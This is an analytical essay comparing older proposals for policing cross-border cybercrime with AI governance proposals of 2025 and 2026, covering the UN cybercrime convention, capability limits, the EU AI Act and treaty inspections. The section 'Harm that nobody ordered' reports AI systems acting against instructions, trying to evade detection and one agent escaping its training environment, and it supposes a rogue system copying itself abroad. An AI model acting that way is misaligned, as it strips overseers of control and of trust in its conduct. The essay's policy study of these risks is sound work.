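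The convention mostly keeps the existing rules on jurisdiction. A member must be able to prosecute offenses on its own territory, and it may also claim those committed by or against its citizens. If several countries have a claim, they should consult each other, but none has priority. Under Article 5, in the text published as the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), the treaty does not entitle any state to do in another's territory what that country's law reserves for its own authorities. Governments have therefore accepted the less demanding kind of cooperation, sharing evidence, and kept foreign police out unless the host country agrees.

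States have also kept some ways to avoid their obligations. Blum observed in 2015 that "we've allowed states to pick and choose their obligations", and the first three states to ratify the UN cybercrime convention did so. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, a list of signatures and reservations, shows that Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam all rejected the clause that sends disputes to the International Court of Justice. Vietnam will use the treaty as a basis for extradition only with countries that do the same. Qatar opted out of three articles on sexual offenses, including the one on sharing intimate images without consent.

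Human rights groups, by contrast, complain that the treaty may make cooperation too easy for repressive governments. A country that punishes criticism of its rulers with four years in prison could ask another member for a critic's emails. Global Network Initiative's *Shaping the UN Cybercrime Convention* says that negotiators deliberately left key definitions open-ended. During the negotiations, more than 40 governments in the Freedom Online Coalition, including the United States, warned that the treaty could serve as a tool for "domestic and transnational repression", according to CEPA, a think tank.

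Propp and Kennedy-Mayo found that the safeguards in the final text go further than those in earlier UN crime treaties, with provisions on human rights, due process, personal data and discrimination. They also report the critics' reply that each country applies the safeguards within its own legal system. The safeguards may therefore work well when a repressive government asks a democracy for evidence, but badly when it asks another repressive government.

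Some countries already want to extend the treaty. In *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, Anjum and Abdalla (2026) describe a Russian draft protocol covering "extremism" and offenses involving historical content, and a Chinese proposal to criminalize deliberately spreading false information with AI. The European Union and Britain want evidence of a gap in existing law before they add offenses. Democracies largely kept such offenses out of the original treaty, according to the legal website Just Security, but negotiations on a protocol could begin as early as 2027. Members have not yet agreed on rules for how outside groups may take part in their meetings.

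In a case like OxOmar's, the convention would help most with finding the hacker. Investigators had six suspects in several countries, and if those countries were members, Israel could ask each of them to preserve and hand over records. Israel might still not get the most useful records. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo note that most of the data foreign governments want is stored in the United States, and argue that the treaty would be much less effective if the United States did not join. Saudi Arabia, Israel and Mexico, the three countries in the OxOmar case, would also have to join. Saudi Arabia had signed by mid-2026. The Dutch Treaty Database did not list Israel or Mexico at that point, though more countries have signed since.

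Once Israel knew where he was, it could use the treaty to formally ask Mexico to extradite him, but Israeli police still could not arrest him in Mexico themselves. Israel would also have to make sure its own law covered the Israelis who hacked Saudis in revenge.

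## How do their proposals compare with calls for international AI governance?

Blum and Wittes published their book in 2015, years before companies began selling general-purpose AI models, so any comparison with the AI proposals of 2025 and 2026 is a later reader's inference. In 2016 Blum, Dustin Lewis and Naz Modirzadeh studied a related subject, accountability for "war algorithms", software that can operate in armed conflict. The 2025 and 2026 proposals mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few companies build.

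### The Security Council meeting

In September 2025, more than 200 world leaders, Nobel laureates and other experts signed a letter calling for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, also asked for international rules on September 23, 2026. They told the UN Security Council that countries have to set safeguards before the technology becomes too powerful to control, according to *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News.

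Their requests were fairly modest. Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and fast systems for reporting AI incidents. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and a way for states to assess frontier models for themselves. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

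Bengio spoke as co-chair of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025. The panel's forty experts assess the evidence on AI and report every year, but they cannot inspect a company or tell a government what to do. The panel's work is close to the intelligence sharing that Blum recommended, the form of cooperation that requires the least from states. The panel may still matter, because governments are unlikely to accept limits on AI while they disagree about how dangerous it is.

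International lawyers have also started to respond. A week before the meeting, Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that the companies' warnings call for urgent legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, had already helped find a way around deadlocked governments when he and other experts formed the Oxford Process during the COVID-19 pandemic. The group issued statements on how existing international law applies to cyber operations against targets such as hospitals and elections. According to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, more than 100 specialists signed each statement, and the group plans to take up AI next. These statements are not binding, and they are most useful where the law already has a relevant rule. But it is much less clear that any existing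 rule forbids a company from training a dangerous model.

### Limits on capability

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, may become relative to humans. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present the limits as a way to preserve humanity's control over its own future. AI companies would agree on the limits and commit to following them. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The companies would need to act together because a company that was cautious alone would fall behind. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in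 September "at a real competitive cost".

A limit of this kind has to be set as a number, and a week earlier Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested using perplexity. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, or small piece of text. Its log-perplexity on a text is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, so a lower score means better prediction. Pachocki expected new "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. If those figures use natural logarithms, the model's average uncertainty at that level is about the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens.

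Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that the scores are not comparable between companies, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with values of −ln p that add up to 90 for each. A model that splits the passage into 130 tokens scores 0.69 per token, while one that splits it into 180 scores 0.5 and looks much more capable. Companies could fix this by testing on the same text and dividing by the number of characters instead of the number of tokens.

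Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Perplexity measures a model after its first stage of training, when it has only learned to predict text. It does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve problems and write code. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called perplexity an excellent research tool, but wrote that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit and that a complete system would need to make up for them. The missing second stage is an obvious worry, since a company might respect the limit and still make its model much more dangerous through reinforcement learning. Kaplan nevertheless published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures.

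Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI has separately suggested an international body that could slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

Some outside checking already happens. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several organizations about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have, so that they can verify safety practices and report incidents. The evaluation group METR has tried something similar. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its researchers' main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence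 they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Readers who trust METR may accept conclusions that rest partly on evidence they can't see, but the Chinese government would have little reason to accept an American group's word about an American company.

### A treaty with inspections

The most restrictive proposals would stop the development of superintelligence. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would kill everyone. The treaty would bind states, and according to its preamble, its stability depends on their ability to verify each other's compliance.

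One detailed plan for such an agreement would begin with a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit the computation anyone may use to train a model. The members would track the specialized chips that training requires and check what people use them for. They would outlaw research that leads toward superintelligence or would make cheating easier to hide. Yudkowsky and Soares also think states should be prepared, as a last resort, to destroy a data center that breaks the rules.

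That last step would raise the same legal question as the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, in a harder form. Supporters of the doctrine can at least point to an armed attack that a terrorist group has already carried out, whereas a company training a model hasn't attacked anyone. A state that joined the treaty could consent in advance to some kinds of enforcement, but a state that stayed out would not have given that consent.

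### The EU AI Act and foreign companies

The European Union's AI Act already applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and to some AI systems abroad if people use their output in the EU. The makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and can require it to withdraw a model from the market.

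The EU AI Act's reach resembles that of the American bribery law Blum described, except that it depends on a company's European business. Such a law can work without foreign police when its target wants something the regulator can withhold. OpenAI wants European customers, so the Commission can pressure it without sending anyone to California. Israel had no such leverage over OxOmar, who wanted nothing it could withhold. The Act has less force against a company that leaves the European market or keeps its best model for internal use.

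The reporting rules have gaps too. Only the Commission enforces the Act's rules on AI models, but the law's definition of a serious incident focuses on finished AI systems. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, a frontier model could be involved in a serious event that no one has to report, if the event caused no physical damage. The Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that also cover serious cybersecurity breaches.

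### Five differences

| | Blum and Wittes | AI proposals of 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of danger | Potentially anyone, since billions of people can use the technology | A few developers and the systems they build |
| Point of control | The attacker and the territory he acts from | The training and release of models, and the chips |
| States that matter most | Weak states, and those unwilling to police attackers | The United States and China |
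| Legal basis | Consent for joint policing, plus more extraterritorial law; Blum predicts some use of force | Company promises, market rules or a treaty; force in the most restrictive version |
| Enforcement | Police cooperation, extradition, perhaps a multinational force | Reporting, audits and inspections; fines in the EU |

Most of the other differences between the proposals follow from where the danger comes from. OxOmar needed only a computer and an internet connection, so the police had to look for one person among billions, and only after he had done the damage. A company that trains a frontier model needs many chips and a lot of electricity and money. Governments know which companies these are and where they work, and can act before anyone is hurt.

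The events of June 2026 show how much control this gives to one state. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that US government action took two of America's most capable AI models offline worldwide for 18 days. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the government that month in effect limited how Anthropic could release its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. American officials could act on American companies at home, and people in every other country lost access, which is the opposite of the problem Israel had with OxOmar.

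This was unilateral action with large effects abroad, as Blum expected of powerful states, though it required no claim to authority over foreigners. Other governments may see the result as dependence. At the UN in September, President Emmanuel Macron of France urged countries to pool their computing power, build a shared open-source model and refuse to become "vassals" of either superpower, according to Hendrix (2026) in *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*.

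Blum's concern for weak states currently has little bearing on frontier AI. The United States and China are able to police the companies on their territory, and the dispute is about whether they want to. Training police in Somalia would not change that. Weak states might matter more if a treaty existed and companies began moving chips to places inspectors could not go.

Both sets of proposals are weak on enforcement. Urban complained that Blum and Wittes never explain how to get beyond police liaison, and Altman and Brockman don't explain who would enforce their limits. The treaty's supporters have thought about enforcement much more, but they ask far more of governments than Blum did. Mexico would have had to let in a few Israeli detectives, whereas the United States and China would each have to let inspectors into the data centers they expect their future power to depend on.

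Having only a few AI developers makes control easier, but Bengio told the Council that concentration of power was itself one of the three main threats from AI, along with catastrophic misuse and loss of control. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned that week of an "extraordinary transfer of power" from governments to a few companies and individuals. Hobbes's bargain depends on the state being stronger than those it protects people from. Unlike a hacker with stolen card numbers, a company with a superintelligent model would put that in doubt.

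### Open-weight models

The contrast between the two approaches weakens once a developer publishes an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. People with suitable computers can then run and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. The developer can't take it back, so if the US government had wanted to take such a model offline in June 2026, it would have had to find every copy in every country, which is very close to the problem in the book.

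Governments also disagree about whether this spread is a danger. China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, called on countries to promote open-source models, and Macron wants to build one. Both see such models partly as protection against dependence on other countries' technology.

A limit on frontier models would still affect what the public can eventually download, because if no company may exceed a certain level of capability, nobody can publish a model above it. But slower developers could keep catching up, and many people might in time have models just below the limit.

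Where the threshold is set therefore matters a great deal. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but a model could pass that test inside a well-run company and still be very useful to a criminal who downloads it and does not monitor it. Limits designed to prevent loss of control would not necessarily prevent the misuse that worried Blum and Wittes. Societies would still need better defenses and police who can work across borders, and limits on the frontier might give them more time to prepare.

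Widely available AI tools have a similar effect even when the model stays on a company's servers. The company can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts, so one point of control remains. But it has to spot a few attackers among a huge number of ordinary users, as governments must in the book's account.

### Harm that nobody ordered

Every threat in the book has a person behind it. Mijangos chose his victims, and even the robot spider has an owner in Provence. But an AI system may cause harm abroad that no one intended. Bengio told the Security Council that some companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. OpenAI's pause in September followed an AI agent's escape from the company's closed training environment.

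Suppose such a system breaks into computers in another country. The three grounds for jurisdiction in the OxOmar case still partly apply. The country where the system runs can rely on territory, the developer's home country on nationality, and the country with the damaged computers on the harm. But there may be nobody to extradite, because most serious crimes require intent or at least recklessness, and the engineers may have had neither. The categories of crime and war fit even less well, because no person committed the crime and no state or armed group launched the attack.

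This case is easier than OxOmar's in one respect. If investigators can trace the system to a company, they know whom to sue and which government can order a shutdown. Safety and liability rules would probably do more good here than criminal law, which is why the duty to report incidents matters. The case is much harder if the system is an altered open-weight model on a stranger's machine, or if it has copied itself to several countries. Victims then face the attribution problem described in the book, and there may also be no human culprit.

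Lawyers have only begun to work on such cases. A forum described in Harvard Law School's *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?* (2026) discussed how government should respond to an AI-related cyberattack. *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, on the blog Future of Citizenship, addresses how international law applies to using force to stop a rogue AI. A state trying to stop one might want to disable servers in a country whose government had done nothing wrong and might not know about the system.

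### The United States and China

The main obstacle to the more ambitious proposals is rivalry between the two countries that lead in AI. President Donald Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for the technology. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global governance. By contrast, Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the companies' warnings were right and promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

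China's ambassador, Fu, sounded more cooperative but did not offer to limit Chinese models. He spoke of solidarity and giving equal importance to development and security, and warned against forming a technology "clique" and forcing other countries to take sides. He also recommended open-source models, which are among the hardest to control after release.

Each side also suspects the other's motives. Trump has called opposition to data centers a Chinese psychological operation, and Chinese state media have made the same accusation about American calls for AI safety. Hendrix quotes Elisabeth Siegel of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who traces both accusations to the lack of an independent way to verify AI companies' claims. If Siegel is right, better verification would help even before the two governments trust each other.

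Rivalry is a bigger problem for AI limits than for cooperation against cybercrime. A government usually gives up little by handing over a hacker, but if it holds back its AI companies and a rival cheats, it may lose its lead and may not find out in time.

Altman told the Council that competing countries had cooperated before when faced with a powerful new technology. Bengio's argument was closer to Blum's, since he said no member of the Council could contain the threat alone. At a summit in Washington that same week, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to continue talks on AI and to set up a channel for discussing serious AI security incidents. Howard Fei, a graduate student at Johns Hopkins University, argued in Tech Policy Press that the two leaders should also agree on limits for AI-enabled worms, malicious programs that copy themselves from one network to the next. Neither country could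 be sure such a worm would stay out of its own networks.

The summit makes narrow agreements more plausible. A channel for incidents would require very little of either side, and a ban on using AI to make biological weapons would take away nothing that either government says it wants. The US and China, like most countries, already belong to a 1972 treaty against biological weapons, though it has never had an inspection system. Limits on capability are much less likely, because they would restrain the two countries where they compete hardest. But the US government restricted its own companies in June, three months before it rejected global rules. It may therefore accept limits that it sets itself, and China could also set its own limits, without either government signing a treaty.
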